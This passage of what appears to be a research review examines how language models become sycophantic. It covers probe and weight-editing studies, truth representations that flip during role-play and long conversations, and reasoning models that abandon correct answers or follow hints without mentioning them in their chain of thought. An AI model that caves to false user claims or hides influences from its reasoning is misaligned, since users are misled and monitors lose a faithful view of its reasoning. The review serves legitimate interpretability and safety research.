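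Pandey replies that the limited overlap comes from differences in prompt format, which using identical templates for both tasks avoids. But Pandey's templates also differ between the tasks. In one, a user asks "Am I correct?", and the other is a true-or-false question. Elsewhere in the paper, Pandey cites this difference as evidence that the overlap doesn't depend on the template. The two studies differ more in what they compare. Pandey compares wrong claims with right ones, while Genadi and colleagues compare models that change their answer with models that don't. The kind of pressure also differs. A user who only expresses doubt gives no false answer for the model to detect, and doubt works through largely different early attention heads.

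### One matrix in one MLP

Other work places the mechanism outside the attention heads altogether. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, reports that a single MLP weight matrix mediates sycophancy in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. One can write any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes one output direction u, with strength σ. Shrinking the strongest part reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, depending on the model. Strengthening it raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

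Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, uses the strengths σ to identify the layer from the weights alone, before testing any behaviour, and to predict where the method will fail. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where many parts of the spectrum contribute to compliance and changing a single layer doesn't work. Strong compression damages other abilities, but in Gemma-4-E2B the intervention both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

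These findings are compatible with the work on attention heads. Only attention heads can move the user's opinion to the last-token position, and an MLP could then convert that information into agreement. Interrupting either step would reduce sycophancy. Both steps seem more spread out in Mistral-7B-v0.3, where Noël found no single matrix to edit and Chen and colleagues found the opinion signal distributed across more attention heads than in Llama-3.1-8B.

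Pandey's experiments on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B also point to a role for MLPs. Pandey disabled 16 of them one at a time, and three late ones had large effects on whether the model agreed while barely changing the output of the shared heads. Disabling the MLP in layer 78 shifted the logits by 4.70 towards agreement, and disabling the one in layer 70 shifted them by 1.72 away from it.

The claim that sycophancy has a single location in the model is harder to accept. *Gotta Catch them all* reports that adding certain directions to neutral runs reproduced most of the sycophantic behaviour, while removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed it by less than 7%. A direction that can cause sycophancy may therefore be only one of several causes. Noël's edits avoid this objection because they reduce sycophancy by removing the strongest part of a weight matrix. But that part probably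 affects much more than deference, and the edited models may have become less responsive to whatever the prompt asserts, true or false.

### When the user's claim counts as evidence

That possibility leads to a third account, in which the model treats the user's claim as information about the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this account on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed apparently credible sources, such as experts and reference works, far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user more often than a neutral third party.

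The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases, so the models don't seem to agree with the user only when the user will see the answer. This doesn't rule out a bias towards users, because a habit of deference learned in training could carry over to the private condition.

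Models that resisted users also tended to resist credible sources. On a set where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and a credible source's answer in 27%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

Shapira and colleagues looked for a mechanism shared by sycophancy and acceptance of reliable claims in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Using only examples of sycophancy, they selected 1,000 weights in each model, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, and performance on general tasks stayed close to normal. But the models also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools when their first answer had been wrong. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they used different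 examples of sycophancy. The two mechanisms therefore overlap but are not identical.

If the model treats a user's claim as evidence, the user's endorsement should weaken the error signal itself, and an expert's should weaken it more. We can't tell from Pandey's data whether this happens, because the users' claims and the plain statements come from different questions. A researcher could present the same false statement with no speaker, with an ordinary user and with an expert, and measure the signal only where the model gives in. If the signal stayed equally strong in all three versions, that would support Pandey's account. If it shrank as the speaker became more credible, that would mean the model's assessment of the claim had changed along with its answer.

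## Can a conversation change what the model represents as true?

A lie detector that reads activations can catch a lie only if the model outputs one answer while representing another as true. If the geography teacher's message also made the model represent "Sydney" as true, the detector would miss the error. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe something close to this in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. After a few turns of conversation, a probe that had ranked true answers above false ones ranked the false ones higher, and the model's own answers had changed too. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found that playing a historical character barely changed what Llama-3.3-70B represented as true, even while it answered in character.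 The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams put different things into the prompt and read different tokens.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions, half of them with "yes" as the correct answer. Some covered general science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") or basic facts about the model, and others covered the topic of a particular conversation. For each question, the team filled in the assistant's answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded the activations at that token. This lets a probe score answers the model would never have chosen. They then trained the probe, a logistic regression, to separate correct answers from wrong ones, using only general questions with nothing before them.

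To follow the probe through a conversation, they added up how far it separates the two answers to each question:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, before conversion to a probability. The correct answer is a⁺ and the wrong one is a⁻. A negative margin means the probe tends to score wrong answers above correct ones. Because the margin is a sum, a few questions can dominate it. If two questions contribute +3 each and a third contributes −8, the margin is −2, even though the probe ranks two of the three correctly.

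In the first test, the user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every true answer. The assistant agrees, then answers two questions falsely, saying, for example, that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Over these three turns, the margin on new general questions went from positive to negative, and Gemma's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A direction trained on ethical questions also flipped. Qwen3-14B showed the same flips, with more noise.

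Like Jayabahu's ally-trained probes, this probe may have learned the expected answer instead of the true one. Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy, adding opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelling the answers by the real facts. This favours a direction that works in both ordinary and opposite-day settings.

### Conversations that flip the sturdier probe

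The team then tested this sturdier probe on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, a role-play, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had produced neither of them. The researchers replayed the scripts as if it had, and then asked their questions. These are the percentages Gemma answered correctly:

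| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The probe changed in the same way as the answers. Its margin on the topical questions had turned negative by the end of both conversations, but it still ranked the general facts correctly, so it hadn't simply stopped working in long contexts. The chakra conversation is the better evidence, since nobody can check the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" and the labels assume the answer is no.

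The probes began to read general facts reliably at around layers 24 to 26, somewhat over a third of the way through the network. The topical answers ranked backwards from about that point onwards, with no earlier stretch of layers in which they ranked correctly. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes, by contrast, tracked the truth for many layers and reversed only near the end.

When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies instead of using scripted ones, the margin flipped in much the same way. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. When the researchers added one turn to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that this was an evaluation and the assistant criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved a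 long way back towards the correct answers, though not past zero.

Stories had much less effect. After the assistant wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the representation of related facts hardly changed. A story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation on the same theme. The flip also seemed to depend on model size. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, which may just be worse at using a long context.

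### What the sturdier probe could be detecting

Training on opposite day separates the correct answer from the expected output, but not from what the speaker seriously maintains, because the false replies are openly part of a game. In the chakra conversation, the assistant makes its claims in earnest. A probe that detected what the assistant currently maintains would therefore pass the opposite-day training and still flip after that conversation. Its output would also shift with each side of an argument and change little after a story, as the more robust probe's did.

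Lampinen and colleagues favour a similar reading. They attribute the changes to the role the model is playing, not to a change in its knowledge. The self-critique fits this reading, but the scripted critique specified which earlier claims were misleading, so it may have supplied part of the correction.

The model may still represent the correct answers despite the backward score. To find out, a researcher could train a probe with correct labels on topical questions asked before and after several such conversations, then test it on a new conversation. The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues can't replace this supervised probe. Lampinen and colleagues ran that method 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified general questions with at least 90% accuracy in a held-out prompt. After a long conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance even on general questions.

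The team also found that the effect of steering can change over a conversation. When nothing precedes the question, steering Gemma along a direction taken from the token before the answer pushes it towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering pushed it towards "no", while after the consciousness conversation it had roughly its usual effect. Because this direction comes from a different token than the factuality direction, the experiment doesn't establish that the flipped representation causes the flipped answers.

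### Falsehoods that Darwin would have believed

A model that plays Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. To find out whether it also represents this as true, Sturgeon and colleagues compared false statements that Darwin's contemporaries would have believed, such as the one about the aether, with false statements on similar topics that they would have rejected. If the role changes what the model represents as true, only the first group should move towards "true", whereas a general effect of adding a long prompt would move both.

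The team used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five of them types such as a Victorian spiritualist, with 120 statements of each kind per persona. They trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements collected by Marks and Tegmark, and read each historical claim at its last token, in the user's turn. To compare models, they rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

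calibrated score = (s − mean of false) / (mean of true − mean of false)

The lift is the change in this rescaled score. For example, if false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a claim whose raw score rises from −1 to −0.5 has a rescaled score that rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a lift of 0.1.

A system prompt was enough to make Llama identify as the character every time. The researchers also tried three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions with answers in character. Character training used a written description of the persona's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer replies that fit it, and then trained it on self-descriptions in character. The third kind fine-tuned the model on narrow bad material, such as harmful medical advice, which makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. For the misaligned models, the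 main reported lift is for falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

They added two behavioural tests. In one, they put the false claim into the assistant's turn, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", and counted how often the model stood by it. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

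| Training | Lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The lifts aren't quite comparable. The 0.124 figure is the rise in believed falsehoods relative to rejected ones at layer 30. At layer 56, where the team measured the misaligned model, the same rise was 0.201. The misaligned model's lift comes from the two categories that moved most, while its behavioural rates cover all 13 categories, including neutral ones. The order of the lifts is therefore more certain than the size of the gaps between them. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained character models with the same recipe and amount of data as the misaligned ones, and the character models still moved less.

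In the last two rows, the character-trained model defended its falsehoods slightly more often than the misaligned one did, even though its probe score had a smaller lift. For individual statements, probe scores and defence rates were related, but only loosely. Claims one standard deviation below the average probe score were defended about 7% of the time, and those one standard deviation above it about 27% of the time.

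Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment changes a model's worldview, while persona fine-tuning only selects a character the model already contains. Their evidence is that the truth direction after misalignment had a cosine of about 0.58 with the original, compared with 0.97 after persona fine-tuning. Their own character-trained models weaken this argument. At the same layer, the cosine for those models was only 0.40, so their truth direction had turned further than the misaligned model's, even though their falsehoods had moved less. The argument also relies on ordinary cosines, which Ying and colleagues showed are a poor guide to how similarly two probes behave.

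### The trace that role-play leaves

Even the lighter methods had some effect on the model's truth representations. With a system prompt, raw probe scores at layer 30 fell for every kind of statement, including true ones, but they fell less for falsehoods the persona would have believed (0.91) than for falsehoods it would have rejected (1.88). Falsehoods that fit the persona therefore scored as less false than the others. This held for all 15 personas under both prompting and persona fine-tuning.

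Part of the trace has little to do with the particular persona. In another version, the researchers gave Llama a set of 32 questions and answers about the persona's life without naming the person. The difference between the two kinds of falsehood was 0.88, compared with 0.67 for facts from the lives of the other personas and 0.33 for neutral encyclopaedia-style facts. For persona fine-tuning, the difference nearly disappeared at layer 56 when the team retrained the probe on the fine-tuned model.

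The behaviour was also selective. After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended 64.9% of the true claims the persona would have accepted, 14.2% of the falsehoods the persona would have believed, and 0.5% of the falsehoods it would have rejected. Llama often withdrew a claim while staying in character. Character training went further, and it also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

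The model can distinguish what a character would endorse from what is true. A separate probe told believed falsehoods from rejected ones with 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). But some of that accuracy may come from differences in subject matter. The prompt for believed falsehoods specified superseded theories and common misconceptions, while the one for rejected falsehoods also specified invented historical events. A probe could learn to tell these apart without representing anyone's opinion.

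### Context, instructions and the missing labels

Two other studies measure how far truth representations move, but their main measures turn out not to depend on which statements are true. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on fact-checking claims, film plots, legal texts and general knowledge. They told the model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and recorded the last activation before it replied. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false reply from the one for the true reply, and computed the angle between the results with context (v_c) and without it (v_n):

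θ = arccos[(v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)]

The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers and was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral. After that, it mostly stayed the same, but in three of the models it grew again when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge. In Llama's last layer, a contradictory passage turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. Passages that agreed with the model's knowledge turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than random text did.

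It's tempting to read this as the truth direction turning under contrary evidence. For a true statement, however, v is the activation for supporting it minus the one for refuting it, and for a false statement the subtraction goes the other way. A statement has the same label with and without the passage, so changing the label reverses both vectors, and

(−v_c) · (−v_n) = v_c · v_n

Adarsh and colleagues would have obtained exactly the same angles if they had labelled their statements true or false at random. The same applies to their second measure, the ratio of the squared lengths of v_c and v_n. Both describe how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim. That may be useful to know, but it can't show that the model has come to represent a false statement as true.

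Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements after telling them to be honest, to be deceptive and judge incorrectly, or simply to judge. Llama-3.1-8B complied well with the deceptive instruction. Its accuracy on simple statements fell to 10.3%, from 97.1% under the honest instruction. Mistral-7B barely complied, with an accuracy of 92.2% under the deceptive instruction.

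For each instruction, the team trained separate probes to predict the answer the model had been told to give, reading the last token before the reply. In Llama, the more robust of their two probe types reached 84% accuracy at its best layer under the honest instruction, 86% under the neutral one and 80% under the deceptive one. They conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers change the output. But under the deceptive instruction the required answer is always the reverse of the truth, so the probe could be reading either the truth or the output, as in Jayabahu's rival trials. Comparing the weights of the honest and deceptive probes could help distinguish the two. Opposite directions would mean that the truth kept its direction and only the labels changed, while the same direction would mean that the probes follow the output.

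Long and colleagues also analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They averaged the features over all statements for each instruction. In Llama, the deceptive averages diverged sharply from the honest ones in layers 10 to 16, while the honest and neutral averages stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. But this averaging would hide a feature that reversed its response to true and false statements. If a feature is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and half of the statements are true, its average is 0.5 both before and after a complete reversal. The divergence must therefore come from something else, most likely a representation of the instruction to deceive.

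### Why the results differ

Lampinen and colleagues read the model's representations at a bare "Yes" or "No", which means nothing without the preceding text. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a full sentence about the aether, which contains the whole claim. The representation of a bare answer therefore probably depends more on the conversation. Whose turn the sentence is in matters less, since Sturgeon's team got similar results when they moved their statements from the user's turn to the assistant's.

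The probes' training data also differ, but training on opposite-day examples can't explain the different results. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the two conversations with the simpler probe, trained without those examples, and the topical answers flipped in much the same way. A probe trained on full statements might still have stayed more accurate in the chakra conversation, but nobody has tried each team's probe in the other's experiment.

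Length alone doesn't explain much either. Three short turns of opposite day were enough to change the model's representations, while a story requested at ten pages changed them little. What the text asserts and who asserts it seem to matter more. By the end of the chakra conversation, the assistant has spent several turns making claims about the topic of the questions. Darwin's system prompt, by contrast, gives his identity, his style and the limits of his knowledge, and the aether first comes up in the test statement. In Lampinen's experiments, the representations of general facts, which the conversations didn't discuss, also held.

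An earlier study, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), offers a possible mechanism. The researchers placed premises before a conclusion and measured how much they changed a truth probe's reading of it. For example, they told the model that December falls in New York's winter, then that June has the shortest days. In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained without any premises gave conclusions an average probability of 0.50 alone, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. When the researchers shifted the activations of supporting premises towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter version, the probe's probability for the conclusions fell by up to about ten percentage points. So a claim that the model represents as true early in a conversation can affect how it represents related claims later. In the models they compared, instruction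 tuning also seemed to make a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when it would otherwise represent them as false.

Not all of this movement reflects reasoning, however. For the same probe, unrelated premises changed the reading about 90% as much as relevant ones, and strings of random characters changed it at least as much. Training the probe with premises present reduced both effects to a little over 50% of the effect of relevant premises. Such effects probably account for some of the shift in any long conversation, but they wouldn't explain why the general facts in Lampinen's study stayed the right way round.

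A direct test would combine the two designs. "Darwin" could defend the aether for five turns, and researchers could then apply both probes to the aether and to a theory that Darwin believed but hadn't mentioned in the conversation. If the probe readings flipped only for the aether, the cause would be the assistant's own assertions rather than the role.

### How close this comes to a user's identity cue

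In these experiments, the assistant plays every role, whether Darwin, a god or a dishonest judge. A user who says "I teach geography" is instead telling the model who is asking, and the model can represent that user's profession without adopting the user's views. Deceptive instructions are even less like the teacher's case because they openly ask for a false answer, and fine-tuning happens before any conversation starts. A passage that contradicts the model's knowledge is more similar, since it also puts a false claim in the prompt, though the claim comes from a document rather than as someone's opinion.

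If the teacher kept talking, the exchange might come to resemble the chakra conversation. Once the model has agreed that the capital is Sydney and built on that for several turns, its own replies assert the falsehood. A probe that worked on the first sycophantic answer might fail on the tenth, though no experiment here has tested this. The first answer differs from later ones because the assistant hasn't yet committed itself to anything.

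In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested how a user responds (asking again, agreeing or objecting) separately from any answer the user supplies. On short factual questions, asking again or agreeing almost never corrected a wrong answer, while supplying the correct one often did. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and applied it unchanged to its second answers. When the model repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe rated it as more likely to be correct on 79 of 80 questions. Tran concludes that the probe tracks whether the model keeps its answer, not whether the answer is true.

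That figure overstates the case because the probe had been trained on first answers to the same questions. A probe with thousands of weights and about 200 training examples can score the wrong answers in its training data close to zero, so almost any change in the activations raises those scores. On new questions, the pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models. Even for Qwen2.5-7B, the probe could be tracking truth while its scores shift upward for repeated answers in general.

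Tran's results for users who supply a wrong answer are more informative. When Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct answer for the user's false one after a single push, the probe scored the new answer as less true than the old one. The probability the model assigned to "true" when asked to judge its answer also fell, by about 0.85 on average. So at that point Qwen had changed its answer but not its assessment of which answer was true. After the chakra conversation, by contrast, Gemma's false answers scored as more factual than the true ones.

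## What changes when the model reasons before it answers?

In the examples so far, the model had to answer the geography teacher immediately, with a word or a letter. Many current models first write out their reasoning, sometimes for thousands of tokens. Each token becomes part of the model's input for the next, so a fact it has written down no longer has to be preserved in the activations alone. If the reasoning includes "the capital is Canberra", the correct answer stays available to the model and any reader until the end.

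When a model reasons before it answers, the shift to Sydney can happen at a particular sentence as well as a particular layer. The middle layers where a model settles on a one-letter answer run again at every token, so its preference can change many times. Researchers can look for the truth in the activations during reasoning, in the reasoning text, or in the output probabilities just before the answer.

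### Does reasoning make models less sycophantic?

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* compares six models with and without reasoning. Its objective questions come from maths, general-knowledge and misconception datasets. In one version the user suggests a wrong answer, and in another a Stanford professor does. These are the percentages of cases in which a model that had answered correctly without a suggestion gave the suggested answer:

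| Model | User: no reasoning → reasoning | Professor: no reasoning → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 |

Reasoning helped five of the six, but it roughly doubled Claude's rate of agreeing with the user.

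Newer results are also mixed. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, all three switched less often from a correct answer to an uncertain one, but more often from an uncertain answer to the user's wrong one. The effect on switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one differed by model.

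How the model uses the extra text seems to matter. Huang and Zhang looked at whether models visibly reworked a problem after the user objected. When Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no new work, it gave in to a fairly confident user 98% of the time. Under that pressure, it also abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Several other models gave up mainly wrong answers, and this tendency appeared along with visible reworking.

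### Following the preference through the text

To see when the preference changes, the researchers behind *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* tracked a logit difference in the three open models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma:

ΔL = logit(unbiased answer) − logit(sycophantic answer)

The unbiased answer is the one the model gives without a suggestion, so a negative ΔL means the model leans towards the user.

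They read these logits at every layer with a tuned lens, the logit lens with a learned translation for each layer:

p(layer ℓ) = softmax(W · Norm(A_ℓ h(layer ℓ) + b_ℓ))

The team fitted the matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ on ordinary text to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. The fit therefore favours the answer the model will end up giving, and may miss a correct answer that later layers discard.

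Before the first word of the reply, the final layer already favoured the suggested answer. This preference was weaker when the prompt asked for reasoning, which the researchers take as a sign that the instruction alone reduces sycophancy. But it may have been weaker only because the model was about to begin a sentence of reasoning rather than give an answer letter.

The team then divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal segments and sorted the cases by outcome. When the model was sycophantic both with and without reasoning, its lean towards the user's answer grew as the reasoning went on. When reasoning had corrected the answer, ΔL moved from the user's answer back to the unbiased one, and when reasoning had caused the error, it moved the other way. They conclude that sycophancy develops during the reasoning and isn't fixed by the prompt.

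Sorting answers by outcome produces much of this pattern on its own. Rescued answers have to end on the unbiased side, and they probably start on the user's side, because the model sides with the user on those questions when it can't reason. The curves also combine factual questions with moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, and even on factual questions the unbiased answer may be wrong. The curves therefore show changes in which answer the model prefers, but they don't establish that the model still represents the truth.

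The reasoning text is more informative about the truth. When a model gave in on a factual question, its reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched abruptly to the user's answer. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the user's answer. This reasoning hardly differed from ordinary reasoning in length, vocabulary or sentence structure, so a superficial check would miss these cases.

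A model can also follow a suggestion without mentioning it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found this in all eleven models tested when the hint was simple, although the rates varied about tenfold. When models had to do some computation to use the hint, they rarely followed it without mentioning it, with one clear exception. "I am sure it is Sydney" is a very simple hint, so we shouldn't expect the reasoning to reveal its influence reliably.

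### Sentences that commit the model

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences that turn a model towards the user's answer. He tested four reasoning models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions that each model usually answered correctly when asked plainly. The user first talked about a worry or a personal experience, then asked the question and suggested a wrong answer.

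To test a sentence, Duszenko let the model complete its reasoning 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct before the sentence − share correct after it

If 14 of 20 completions are correct before the sentence and 3 of 20 after it, its importance is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 is a sycophantic anchor, and one at −0.5 or below is a correct-reasoning anchor. The rest are neutral.

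In one example, a user whose grandmother lived in a village destroyed by a tsunami asks which events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The first four sentences of the model's reasoning support the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but the fifth cites the destroyed village as a reason to choose tidal waves and sedimentation. An experiment with one-letter answers could not show the model using a fact about the user in its argument.

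Duszenko trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each sentence. He also trained a classifier that used only words, weighted by how distinctive they were. The first three columns give the probes' balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%. The last column gives the probes' lead over the word classifier in a separate test, where sentences counted as anchors if their importance was 0.2 or more.

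| Model | Sycophantic vs correct | Sycophantic vs neutral | Correct vs neutral | Lead over words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 77.5% | 64.0% | +15.2 points |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 72.2% | −8.7 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 73.2% | 70.1% | −0.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 76.9% | 70.6% | +2.9 points |

The paper cites Llama's probe scores of 84.6% and 64.0% as evidence that sycophancy leaves a stronger trace than correct reasoning, but those scores come from different comparisons. The fair contrast is between 77.5% for sycophantic anchors and 64.0% for correct-reasoning anchors, since both measure how well a probe tells an anchor from a neutral sentence. Even that gap may be due to the amount of training data, because Llama had 1,462 sycophantic anchors and only 360 correct-reasoning ones. In the other models the gap is 3 to 6 points.

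The count of 1,462 anchors is hard to reconcile with the definition, because it comes from 101 sycophantic replies, an average of about 14 per reply. Accuracy can only range from 0 to 1, so it can't fall by 0.5 more than twice without rising in between. Either the likely outcome swung back and forth throughout these replies, or some of the labels don't follow the formula.

Llama's 15-point lead over the word classifier doesn't establish a hidden internal state either. The activation at the end of a sentence can carry information from the whole conversation, whereas the word classifier presumably used only the sentence. Duszenko also doesn't say whether he kept all the sentences from each conversation together in either the training data or the test data. If he didn't, a probe could do well by recognising the conversation.

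For Falcon, where the text outperformed the activations, he suggests that the signal is in the model's state-space components, a kind of memory that ordinary transformers lack and his probes didn't read. The evidence is contradictory, because the discussion reports exactly 50% for the probes at layer 34, but the 79.3% in the table comes from the same layer.

### Is the correct answer suppressed?

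Duszenko hypothesises that a sycophantic model actively suppresses its knowledge of the correct answer, and that the probes pick up traces of this suppression. His experiment doesn't measure suppression. The probes are trained to separate kinds of sentence, and none is trained to detect the correct answer. Two-fifths of the anchors are false rationalisations, which differ in content from correct reasoning whether or not the model is suppressing anything.

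The closest he comes to tracking the correct answer is a ratio, measured at the end of each sentence:

log [P(correct answer) / P(user's answer)]

In the tsunami example, the log ratio falls from +5.4 to −2.4 at the fifth sentence, so odds of about 220 to 1 for the correct answer become 11 to 1 against it. But the ratio can fall either because the correct answer becomes less probable or because the user's answer becomes more probable. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.30 and the user's 0.10, a ratio of 3. The ratio falls to 0.5 if the correct answer drops to 0.05 or if the user's answer rises to 0.60. Only the first change looks like suppression, and even that is evidence about the output, not the representation behind it.

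For a direct test, researchers could train a probe for the correct option on reasoning without user pressure, check that it still works in conversations with user pressure, and track its score through an anchor sentence. If the score fell, and restoring the lost activation brought back the right answer, that would be evidence of suppression. If the score held steady while the score of a matching probe for the user's option rose, the correct answer would have been outweighed.

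### Is the outcome settled before the reasoning starts?

At the last token of the prompt, Duszenko's probes predicted sycophantic anchors with only 55% to 68% accuracy, rising to between 73% and 78% at the anchors. He infers that the prompt doesn't determine the outcome. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, by contrast, emphasize that the outcome can be predicted before any reasoning. Their probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B predicted whether a hint would change the answer, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82.

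If a probe's scores for the two classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, the AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 correspond to accuracies of about 61% to 74%, which overlap with Duszenko's range. Both studies suggest that the prompt affects how likely sycophancy is but leaves much of the outcome undetermined.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover the hinted letter at different points in reasoning that never mentioned the hint. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 99% at the start, near the 25% chance level in the middle, and 95% at the end. The probes could often recover the letter even when the model hadn't followed the hint, so they weren't simply detecting the model's answer.

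Attention heads could still fetch the hint from the prompt, so the dip in the middle doesn't mean the model had lost it. Likewise, a probe that reads one token in the middle of the reasoning may find no trace of the correct answer, Canberra, even though the model can retrieve it a few sentences later. Mirtaheri and Belkin didn't look for the correct answer, though their method could be adapted to do so.

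### Right reasoning, wrong answer

Sometimes a model reaches the correct answer in its written reasoning but gives a different one in its reply. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged Qwen3-32B eight times in a row on each question. In one case, after a single "Are you sure?", the model returned to the correct option, C, in its reasoning and then answered D.

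On a general-knowledge set, the model with reasoning on switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 12.0% of questions, and in 50.7% of those first switches the reasoning still reached the correct answer. With reasoning off, it switched on 30.1% of questions, and the text still supported the correct answer in 12.8% of those switches. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between text and answer, but the increase is smaller when measured as a share of all questions. Switches that contradicted the model's own text rose from about 4% of questions to 6%. The larger effect of reasoning was to reduce capitulation in which the text did not support the correct answer, from about 26% of questions to 6%.

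Li and colleagues then checked the probability of each answer letter if it came directly after the reasoning. The correct letter was the most probable in 84% of the contradictory cases, and its probability averaged 0.82 across all of them. They think something overrides the correct letter before the model writes its answer. If they sampled the replies, chance could explain part of this, because a letter with a probability of 0.82 is passed over in almost one draw in five, and they selected the cases where the model gave a different letter. They also measured outputs and not activations, so they can't show which layers are responsible. The error may not depend on the user at all, since *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes the same kind of error on logic problems where nobody was disputing the answer.

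*Talked Out of the Truth* found almost no such cases in five newer models that reason about images. Sound reasoning followed by the user's wrong answer made up at most 0.5% of any model's responses, and sycophantic reasoning followed by a correct answer made up at most 3.3%. Scoring explains some of the difference from Li's results. Li's judge read only the reasoning, while the judges in this study also saw the final answer and counted reasoning as sycophantic if it reached the truth and then reversed without new evidence.

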